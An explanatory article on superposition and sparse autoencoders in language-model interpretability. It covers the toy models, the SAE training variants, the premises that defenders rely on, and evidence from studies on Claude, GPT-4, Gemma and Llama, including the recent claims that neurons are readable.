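# Is dictionary learning the right way to read superposition? The case for and against sparse autoencoders

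## Superposition and sparse autoencoders explained

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, in the hope of splitting those signals into parts a person can understand. The signals are long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely means anything on its own. One explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more things than it has numbers, so their representations overlap. The sparse autoencoder is meant to undo this overlap by learning a large dictionary of directions and rebuilding each signal from only a few of them.

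Dictionary learning with sparse autoencoders belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the part of AI research that studies how a model computes its answers. Researchers in the field disagree sharply about the method. Defenders think the dictionary recovers the units a model uses to represent the world. Critics think that much of the dictionary is an artifact of the method, that simpler tools do as well, or that there was little superposition to untangle.

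### What a language model holds at each layer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. If the list has $d$ entries, one can picture it as an arrow in $d$-dimensional space.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer one vector runs through the whole stack. This is the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds something to it, first from an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and then from a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update (leaving out a rescaling step) as

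$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

Since layers only ever add, the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers wrote.

Inside the MLP, a matrix expands the vector into a longer list of numbers. An activation function then acts on each entry. The classic choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A second matrix shrinks the result and writes it back to the stream. Each entry of the longer list, after the activation function, is an MLP neuron.

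There is no reason to expect a single entry of the residual stream to mean anything, because one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the weights that read and write it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. Neurons lack this symmetry because the ReLU acts on each one separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper mostly from the AI company Anthropic, says that neurons therefore have a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes meaningful properties somewhat more likely to line up with single neurons.

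Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition to the definition, requiring that changing the neuron's activation also changes the model's behaviour with respect to each of the unrelated things.

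### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model supposedly represents, such as the text being in French or a clause describing music. Elhage and colleagues admit that they have no definition they are confident in. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that people understand count, the definition would exclude any chemical regularity that a protein-folding model found before chemists did. Their working definition, which they concede is slightly circular, is that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The lack of a firm definition matters because people who disagree about whether a dictionary has found "the" features may disagree about what counts as a feature.

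The linear representation hypothesis concerns how a model stores features, whatever they are. It holds that each feature has a fixed direction in activation space, that features combine by addition, and that the strength of a feature is the length along its direction. If feature $i$ has direction $W_i$ and strength $x_i$, the activation vector is

$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + \dots$$

A feature can be a very complicated function of the text. Only the last step, from feature strengths to activation vector, has to be linear. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Another argument for the hypothesis is that directions are easy to detect. A neuron in the next layer begins by taking a dot product, which means multiplying its weights with the incoming vector entry by entry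 and adding the results. If a feature is a direction, the neuron can pick it out in this single step. The strong version of the hypothesis is that every concept works this way, and the weak version is that some do.

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) point out that the hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. This makes steering possible, which means changing a model's output by adding to or fixing part of its activation vectors. The second is that, for each feature, a dot product with some fixed vector recovers the feature's strength to within a small error. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activation vectors with labelled examples, rely on this. The direction used to write a feature can differ from the direction used to read it. In one of their examples,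 the directions for "cat" and "happy" are not perpendicular, yet two probes separate the features perfectly because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction.

### Why sparse features can share space

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that kept its features strictly perpendicular could store only $d$ of them. But the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. In superposition, a model uses these directions to store more features than the space has dimensions.

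Superposition causes interference between features. When two features' directions overlap, reading one feature picks up some of the other. The dot product measures this overlap, and for two unit-length directions it is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Interference can be positive, which inflates the reading, or negative, which deflates it.

Sparsity keeps interference low. Only the features active on the current token can interfere with one another, and these may be just a few of an enormous number. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King, so a feature representing him is usually inactive and causes no interference.

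The Alignment Forum post *some costs of superposition* gives a rough way to estimate how few features can be active at once. With $m$ features in $d$ dimensions, one active feature typically disturbs the reading of another by about $\sqrt{8 \ln m / d}$ of its own strength. For a million features in a vector of 4,096 numbers, this is 0.16. The disturbances have random signs, so with $k$ features active the noise grows with $\sqrt{k}$ and becomes as strong as the signal at about 37 active features. A model could then represent a million features, but perhaps only a dozen could be active at once with a comfortable margin.

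### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted to see whether a trained network would actually do this. In a language model nobody knows the true features, so they made some up. Their input is a list $x$ of $m$ numbers, each standing for the strength of one feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise falls evenly between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance $I_i$, which says how much an error on it costs. The network must squeeze the list into $d$ dimensions and then recover it:

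$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, and the model uses the transpose of $W$ to reconstruct the features. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $x'$, weighted by each feature's importance. A purely linear version, trained without the ReLU, serves as a comparison.

The linear version never used superposition. With twenty features and five dimensions, it kept the five most important features, perpendicular to each other, and dropped the rest. The ReLU version did the same when features were dense, but stored more of them as they became sparser. For example, with five features and two dimensions, it stored two features at right angles when features were dense, four as two pairs of opposites at 80% sparsity, and all five as a pentagon at 90%.

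Two forces explain the difference. For the linear network the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The left-hand sum shrinks as the network represents more features at full length, which is called feature benefit. The right-hand sum is interference, and every overlap adds to it, whether positive or negative. Under this loss, the benefit of an extra feature never outweighs the interference it adds. With a ReLU at the output and a single feature active at full strength, the interference term becomes $I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)^2$. Negative overlaps then add nothing to the loss, because the ReLU sets them to zero. Small positive overlaps can also add nothing if the network learns a negative bias $b_j$ that pushes them below zero before the ReLU is applied.

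In the experiments, each feature was either not learned, represented in dimensions it shared with other features, or given its own dimension, and the transitions between these outcomes were abrupt. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes the same toy model by the number of features it represents. The directions of up to $d$ features can be perpendicular. When the network represents more than $d$, some directions have to overlap, and it may still leave out some features.

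"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) also tested whether a network can compute with features in superposition, as well as store them. The experiment trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Without superposition, each feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the trained network represented more features than it had neurons and still computed usefully close approximations. The paper suggests that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks" in which every feature has its own neuron, while the neurons in the actual network are polysemantic. It cautions that it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

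### Three directions in a plane

The smallest case that shows everything is three features in two dimensions. If the three are equally important and equally sparse, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle: three unit directions 120 degrees apart. In coordinates,

$$W_1=(1,\,0),\quad W_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad W_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of any two of the vectors is −0.5. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the table of all such products, $W^{\top}W$, the interference matrix. Here it has 1 along the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else.

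Suppose only feature 1 is active, at strength 1. The activation vector is then $W_1$. Its dot products with the three feature directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the negative values to 0, leaving 1, 0 and 0. This recovers the original feature values exactly, even though three features share two dimensions.

Now let features 1 and 2 both be active at strength 1. Their sum is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The network recovers the right two features but at half their true strength, because each feature lowers the other's reading by 0.5.

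When all three features are active, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero. The vector is also zero when no features are active, so no method of reading it can distinguish the two cases.

The harm from this interference depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three features is absent 95% of the time, independently of the others, then among inputs with at least one active feature, about 95% have exactly one, 5% have two, and fewer than one in a thousand have three. If each feature is absent only half the time, the shares are 43%, 43% and 14%, and interference is too frequent for the triangle to be worthwhile.

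When two features are active, the readout method fails even though the activation vector still contains the answer. Every set of strengths that produces the vector has the form $(1+t,\ 1+t,\ t)$, and if strengths cannot be negative, the smallest such set is the true one, $(1, 1, 0)$. A procedure that searched for the smallest non-negative solution would therefore get it right, while a dot product followed by a ReLU gets it half right. Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover sparse lists by searching for small solutions, and Garg and colleagues work out how much the search helps in general. With a search, the number of dimensions needed to store $m$ features with up to $k$ active grows like $k\log(m/k)$. With dot products that must stay accurate for every possible combination of active features, it grows roughly like $k^2\log m$. They also show that adding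 a bias and an activation function to the dot product hardly helps.

That last result applies to sparse autoencoders, which read features in this limited way. If a model packed its features more tightly than the second bound allows, any such reader would fail on some inputs. But the neurons in the model's next layer read features in the same way, so it is unclear what the model would gain by packing them that tightly.

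### The sparse autoencoder step by step

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to deal with superposition if models use it: train models that avoid it, find the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two. Sparse autoencoders take the second approach. Researchers in signal processing had long studied the same underlying problem of how to write a signal as a combination of a few elements from an overcomplete dictionary, one with more directions than the space has dimensions. In the 1990s, vision researchers used this idea, called sparse coding, to break natural images into pieces that resembled what cells in the visual cortex respond to.

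The older algorithms usually ran a new search for every signal, which is too slow for the billions of activation vectors a language model produces. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a single quick estimate. To train one, researchers leave the language model unchanged, run a large amount of text through it, and collect the activation vectors at one place, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. The remaining four steps follow the baseline in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), where $x$ now stands for the activation vector being decomposed.

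1. The encoder computes $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})$. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent, the basic unit of the autoencoder. The corresponding row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction that the latent detects, and the bias sets how strong the match must be before it fires.
2. The decoder computes $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent writes, and the columns together form the dictionary.
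3. The loss compares the two vectors and charges for activity: $\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term adds up all the latent activations and multiplies them by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks.
4. Training adjusts both matrices and the biases to lower the loss, over hundreds of millions or billions of tokens.

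Training uses no labels or list of concepts. Researchers hope that the best way to reconstruct the vectors from few latents is to find the directions that the model itself used. The conditions under which a unique dictionary exists are a separate mathematical question.

The triangle shows how an autoencoder can succeed or fail, and why low reconstruction error is only indirect evidence about the features behind an activation vector. Suppose an autoencoder has no biases and three latents, whose detecting and writing directions are the true $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$. When one feature is active, the right latent fires and the reconstruction is perfect. When two are active, both latents fire at 0.5 and the reconstruction has the right direction but half the length, for a squared error of 0.25. When all three are active, the activation vector is zero, so no latent fires and the reconstruction is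 again perfect, although the autoencoder has missed all three features.

The training penalty uses the sum of the activations, known as the L1 norm, although the aim is to have few active latents. A small change to a weight usually leaves the number of active latents unchanged, so penalising that number directly would give no gradient to train on, whereas the sum does change. The L1 penalty has two side effects. First, an autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making all activations tiny and the dictionary directions correspondingly long, so researchers usually fix the directions at length 1. Second, because the penalty depends on the strength of the activations as well as their number, it makes them too small, an effect called shrinkage. In the triangle with one feature active, the activation that minimises $(1-z)^2+\lambda z$ is $1-\lambda/2$, so with $\lambda=0.2$ the latent's activation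 is 0.9 when the true value is 1.

Three numbers describe a finished autoencoder. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the reconstruction captures. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average vector, so a perfect reconstruction scores 100%. The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the number of dimensions in the activation vector. Shu and colleagues report that the Llama Scope autoencoders, for the 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Llama 3.1, have about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, giving expansion factors of 8 and 32. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

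At that size, many latents can die, meaning they stop firing altogether. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures they saw up to 90% of latents die. They cut the share to 7% in their largest autoencoder by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

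Using more active latents improves explained variance but raises L0, so people compare autoencoders by how well they reconstruct at a given L0. Doing well on this comparison doesn't guarantee that a dictionary is informative. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent by having a direction for every possible vector, but nobody would learn anything from it.

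### Five ways to enforce sparsity

Most of the variants in use differ in how they keep the number of active latents down.

The **ReLU** version, described above, uses an L1 penalty to push activations down and a ReLU to set negative values to zero. The researcher tunes $\lambda$ until the L0 looks right.

**TopK**, which Gao and colleagues adopted for language models, keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets all others to zero. It needs no penalty, so it avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes, and the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing $k$.

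**BatchTopK** (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*) lets the number of active latents vary between tokens, on the grounds that some tokens carry more information than others. During training, it keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens. After training, it uses a single fixed threshold instead. In the paper's tests, some tokens used one latent and others more than 80.

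**JumpReLU** gives each latent its own learned threshold. Activations below the threshold become zero, and those above it pass through unchanged. The loss directly penalises the number of active latents. That count has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one.

**Matryoshka** autoencoders, named after the Russian nesting dolls, can use any of these activation rules but change the training objective. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) put the latents in a fixed order and require the first few to rebuild the input on their own, then a longer run that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors at every size, which pushes general concepts towards the front and leaves specific ones for the back, but makes reconstruction slightly worse.

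A transcoder, like a sparse autoencoder, has an encoder, a decoder and sparse latents, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Its latents therefore approximate a step of the model's computation, while a sparse autoencoder's latents describe the model's state at one point.

Whichever version they use, researchers get thousands or millions of unlabelled latents. They usually name a latent by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what those passages have in common. People first did this by hand, but language models now do most of it.

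## What defenders claim and the evidence they began with

A dictionary full of latents with sensible names is encouraging, but defenders of sparse autoencoders want to conclude more from it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) names three ideas behind the method: features are directions, models store them in superposition, and dictionary learning can recover them. The argument for using the method needs more than these three ideas. In full, it has six premises, and critics have attacked all of them.

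1. *Models store features in superposition.* Some critics doubt that real models do this to any great extent. Sharkey and colleagues think it unclear whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful.
2. *A feature is a direction.* Some features may need several dimensions. The months of the year, for instance, seem to lie on a circle.
3. *Sparsity makes the set of directions recoverable.* If several dictionaries rebuild the activation vectors equally well with equally few latents, the vectors alone cannot tell anyone which dictionary is the model's own.
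4. *Training a sparse autoencoder recovers those directions.* Training rewards sparse and accurate reconstruction, and an autoencoder may do better on that measure by carving up concepts differently from the model.
5. *The recovered latents are what the model computes with.* Reconstructions leave something out, and a model that runs on them makes worse predictions. Sharkey and colleagues add that a dictionary describes activation vectors, while the mechanisms that act on them lie in the weights.
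6. *Knowing the latents lets people do things they otherwise could not.* Simpler tools may do as well, and in 2025 Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

### Three strengths of claim

People can defend the method without defending all six premises. The most ambitious claim is that latents are the model's true units, and that a perfect dictionary would therefore list exactly the features the model represents. This claim needs premises 1 to 5. A more modest claim is that latents are one good description among several. It allows that other dictionaries might describe the model just as well, so it can hold even if premise 3 is false. The least ambitious claim is that a dictionary is a search tool. This claim needs only premise 6, because a latent only has to lead researchers to something in the model that they can check in another way.

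Evidence against the true-units claim therefore need not count against dictionaries as a search tool. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the same model and found one latent for San Francisco in the smallest, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. This dependence on dictionary size is awkward for the claim that latents are the model's true units. But someone who wants to know whether the model is processing text about San Francisco could start from any of the three dictionaries.

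In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe feature splitting, in which a single feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. They conjecture that there is still an ideal set of features, which an unlimited dictionary would return, and that smaller dictionaries give coarser summaries of it. But they concede that if some features are continuous families instead of separate directions, no finite list may be the right one, and splitting could go on indefinitely.

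The search-tool claim fails for a given job if a probe trained on a few hundred labelled sentences finds the same thing more reliably, because there is then little reason to train a dictionary. That result would not refute the true-units claim, since a correct list of a model's units could still be a clumsy way to do a particular task.

The original authors mostly did not claim that models are really composed of features. Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether this is true or features are just a convenient description, though they think their results from a second model suggest that features have some existence beyond individual models.

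### A transformer with one layer

Before settling on sparse autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition. Even when they let only one neuron fire at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic.

Polysemantic neurons, which first made many researchers suspect superposition, are not enough to establish premise 1, because they can lower a model's loss even without superposition. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own token, and the model has a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. If the neuron fires only on the first kind, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx0.82$. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires on two kinds, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is only $\ln 2\approx0.69$.

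The team then trained autoencoders on the MLP activation vectors of a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using vectors from 8 billion tokens. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and the team mostly analyzed one with 4,096.

One of these latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. Setting the latent to zero makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron is equivalent to the latent. The neuron whose activity tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The authors say they picked this latent, and the others they studied in detail, because they were easy to test.

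To find out how typical such latents are, Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated 162 latents and neurons blind. Jermyn scored examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have a single meaning if one sees only its strongest responses. A high score required a confident and specific explanation that fitted both the text that activated the unit and the tokens it made more likely. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not even form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The gap is large, but it rests on the ratings of a single co-author.

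An automated test supported the same conclusion. The team gave Anthropic's model Claude an explanation of each unit and asked whether the unit would make a given token more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Patterns in the text could in principle produce readable latents even if the model had learned nothing. To test this, the team shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and trained a dictionary on the scrambled model. Many of its latents fired on a single token, and the team could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training had given the model structure beyond what was in the text. However, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated scores do not detect the difference between trained and random models.

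They also trained a second transformer that differed only in its random seed, and trained a separate dictionary on it. For the median latent, the best match in the other dictionary had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This is some support for premise 3, though a median of 0.72 leaves many latents without a close counterpart.

The best example of what the search tool can find came from base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, and the one with 4,096 had three. One of the three fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the team noticed that it fired on strings that decode to readable text. Probably no one would have thought to build a probe for that in advance.

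Even so, Bricken and colleagues did not use the dictionary for any practical task, so premise 6 remained largely untested. Their test of premise 2 was easy because the MLP's output in a one-layer model affects the predictions almost linearly. They note that this makes linear features more likely than in a deeper model.

### Small models with several layers

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked in parallel on deeper models, training autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. A typical run took less than an hour on one GPU.

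GPT-4 wrote a description of each latent, and GPT-3.5 used it to predict the latent's activations on other passages. The latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The baselines, scored the same way, were random directions, single entries of the residual stream, and directions from two older methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis.

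Latents did much better than all of these in the early layers. By layer 4 they were about level with independent component analysis, and in the final layer they had hardly any advantage. The paper suggests that the autoencoders may work less well in later layers, or that later features may be harder to describe from the text that activates them.

The scores were also uneven. The first five latents in one dictionary got 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The one with the negative score had the description "actions performed by a subject or object", which could apply to almost any sentence.

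According to an appendix, dictionaries with fewer latents than the space has dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones. Dictionaries that small do not require superposition. This matters for premise 1 because it means that interpretable latents alone do not show that a model uses superposition.

The team tested premise 5 with a causal experiment. In one example sentence, Alice and Bob go to the store and Alice gives a snack to someone, so the model should continue with "Bob". They also ran the model on the same sentence with Vanessa in place of Bob, and copied latent activations from that run into the original one. Copying a few latents brought the model's predictions closer to those for the Vanessa sentence than copying the same number of principal components did. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. This is better evidence than a good description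 of a latent, because it concerns what the model does, but it covers only one simple task and one rival method.

Cunningham and colleagues themselves had doubts about premise 3. As they increased the sparsity penalty, reconstruction worsened smoothly, with no kink in the curve to suggest a natural number of active latents. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the vectors, but said it would take many more experiments to confirm. They did not test premise 6 on any practical problem.

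### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

It was still unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Templeton and colleagues tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They say their approach is based on the linear representation hypothesis and superposition, so they started from premises 1 and 2.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were dead.

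The most famous latent fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers fixed the latent at ten times its highest recorded activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

This shows that the direction has an effect that fits its label. But ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range, so we can't infer from the demonstration how the model uses the direction in ordinary text. It also doesn't show that this exact direction is special, since a neighbouring one might have had much the same effect.

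A latent for errors in computer code went through more varied tests. It fired on a misspelled variable in three programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. When the latent was fixed at a high value, the model produced an error message for correct code. Fixing it at a strongly negative value made the model predict the output of working code even though the code had a bug.

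The researchers also studied latents at their natural strength. They gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and switched off the active latents one at a time. The two that most favoured "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Premise 5 requires this kind of evidence, but a few well-chosen examples cannot show that most of the model's computation runs through such latents.

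Coverage was a problem for premise 4. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Concepts that appeared more often in the training text were much more likely to have their own latents. The researchers estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. They thought finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model. However, the reconstruction can still capture a concept that has no latent of its own, because several broader latents can identify it together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City.

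They made one early comparison that bears on premise 6. For a few concepts, they used the handful of examples that had led them to a latent to build a simple probe, subtracting the activation vectors for the negative examples from those for the positive ones. They could not interpret the resulting directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended. This favours latents when examples are scarce, but a probe might do much better with more examples. They themselves said it remained to be seen whether the advantage would matter in practice.

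### GPT-4 and the open dictionaries

A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published their work on GPT-4. They trained their largest autoencoder on 40 billion tokens and showed that reconstruction error fell predictably as they added latents and computing power. Their formula for predicting this error fitted much better when it included some error that would remain however large the dictionary. One explanation they offer is that activation vectors contain other kinds of structure. If so, premise 2 does not cover everything in the vectors.

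"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" also tries to measure dictionary quality more directly. It uses 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as telling positive from negative text, and checks how well the best single latent does on each. Larger dictionaries generally did better. The paper acknowledges that this test assumes researchers already know which features a model should have.

Another test, on the small model GPT-2, measured how widely the effects of removing one latent spread across the model's next-token predictions. By this measure, the effects covered 10–14% of the possible outputs, compared with 60% for removing a single entry of the residual stream. If latents matched separate parts of the computation, removing one should have narrow effects like these, but the result does not prove that latents match separate parts.

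The study made it much more plausible that researchers could train dictionaries for the largest models, but it did less to show that the latents were the right ones. Gao and colleagues report that many randomly sampled activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning. They left practical applications, and therefore premise 6, to future work.

Few outside researchers could check such results, because GPT-4 and Claude are closed models and large dictionaries are expensive to train. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) changed this with *Gemma Scope*, a release of more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total. The autoencoders cover every layer of the two smaller models in Google's open Gemma 2 family and some layers of the largest. The project took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised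 Fine Tuning* (2026) describes a 2025 successor, Gemma Scope 2, which covers the whole Gemma 3 family and includes transcoders.

Gemma Scope gave researchers a way to test the premises more than it gave new evidence for them. Lieberum and colleagues note that researchers had no agreed way to measure an autoencoder's quality. Their open problems include whether sparse autoencoders find the "true" concepts in a model, and whether they improve performance on real tasks in a fair comparison with other methods.

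## Do real models store features in superposition?

Polysemanticity is different from superposition, though people sometimes treat them as the same thing. A polysemantic neuron fires for several unrelated kinds of input. Superposition is one possible explanation, and it requires both that features are directions and that the model stores more of them than it has dimensions. A network can have highly polysemantic neurons even when neither is true.

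This looked like a minor distinction until autumn 2026, when several groups reported that neurons in current language models are far easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. If they are right, premise 1 has lost much of the evidence that first convinced people of it.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, with strengths $a$ and $b$, like this:

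$$n_1 = 2a+b,\qquad n_2=a+2b$$

Each neuron responds to both features, so anyone who studied the neurons one at a time would call them polysemantic. But the two features occupy two dimensions, so we can recover them exactly without an overcomplete dictionary, as $a=(2n_1-n_2)/3$ and $b=(2n_2-n_1)/3$.

An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, sets aside the purest version of this case, a rotated copy of a tidy arrangement, as trivial. It can still matter in practice. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that neurons give less complete and less interpretable explanations of AlexNet, an early image classifier, than principal components do. Because principal components are perpendicular and cannot outnumber the neurons, this is evidence that AlexNet's neurons line up badly with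 its features, but not that it has more features than neurons.

The privileged basis of MLP neurons favours features that match single neurons, but it doesn't necessarily prevent superposition. Mixing two features in one neuron is harmful mainly when both are active at once. If that rarely happens, training puts little pressure on the model to separate them.

Sometimes the computation itself calls for mixing. To multiply two numbers, a network can use

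$$xy=\tfrac14(x+y)^2-\tfrac14(x-y)^2$$

and approximate each square with a few neurons. A researcher who varied $x$ and $y$ one at a time would find neurons that fire when either is large, and might conclude that they have two unrelated jobs. Someone else could say that $x+y$ is the feature and that the neurons are perfectly clean. Without a firm definition of a feature, it is hard to say who is right.

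A network could even use a code with no feature directions. Ten neurons that are each on or off can label 1,024 items, with each neuron on for 512 items that may have nothing in common. The linear representation hypothesis requires features to have strengths that add up, but these items have no such strengths, and the network cannot represent two of them at once. A sparse autoencoder might still assign a latent to each item, and its dictionary would then misrepresent how the network stores them.

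### Clean neurons and a crowded stream

A model can also have readable neurons in one part and superposition in another. MLP neurons have a privileged basis, but the residual stream, where researchers train most sparse autoencoders, does not. We therefore can't determine whether the residual stream holds more features than dimensions by inspecting its entries one by one, and evidence about neurons isn't enough to establish this either.

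If anything, readable neurons make superposition in the stream more likely. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP block has 14,336 neurons, while the stream has only 4,096 dimensions. Each neuron writes to the stream by adding a fixed vector scaled by its activation, so the model's 32 layers have 458,752 writing directions in total. Even if a hundred neurons shared each concept, there would be about 4,600 concepts for 4,096 dimensions. This doesn't prove superposition, because some concepts may be sums of others and so need no extra dimensions. For example, New York City could be the sum of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state".

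Researchers comparing sparse autoencoders with neurons have often used the output of the MLP block and called its entries neurons. But by that point the block's second matrix has mixed all the neurons together, and the output has no privileged basis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the research lab Transluce, instead uses the activations before that matrix.

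They looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a model's behaviour on one task, in this case subject-verb agreement (continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is", for example). For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to estimate how much each unit influenced the choice of verb. They then kept the most influential units, replaced the activations of all the others with their averages, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained on 40 new pairs.

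In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from entries of the block's output. Using neurons closed much of the gap with the Llama Scope autoencoders, and a better method of estimating influence closed the rest. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. Neurons also have no reconstruction error, whereas circuits built from latents could include an extra unit for whatever the autoencoder missed.

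Arora and colleagues then asked the model questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic researchers had studied the same task in a different model using cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of several layers at once. They had found groups of latents for steps such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Arora's team found 257 influential neurons, hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into the same six groups. When Arora's team suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Turning a single "say a capital" neuron up or down could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions.

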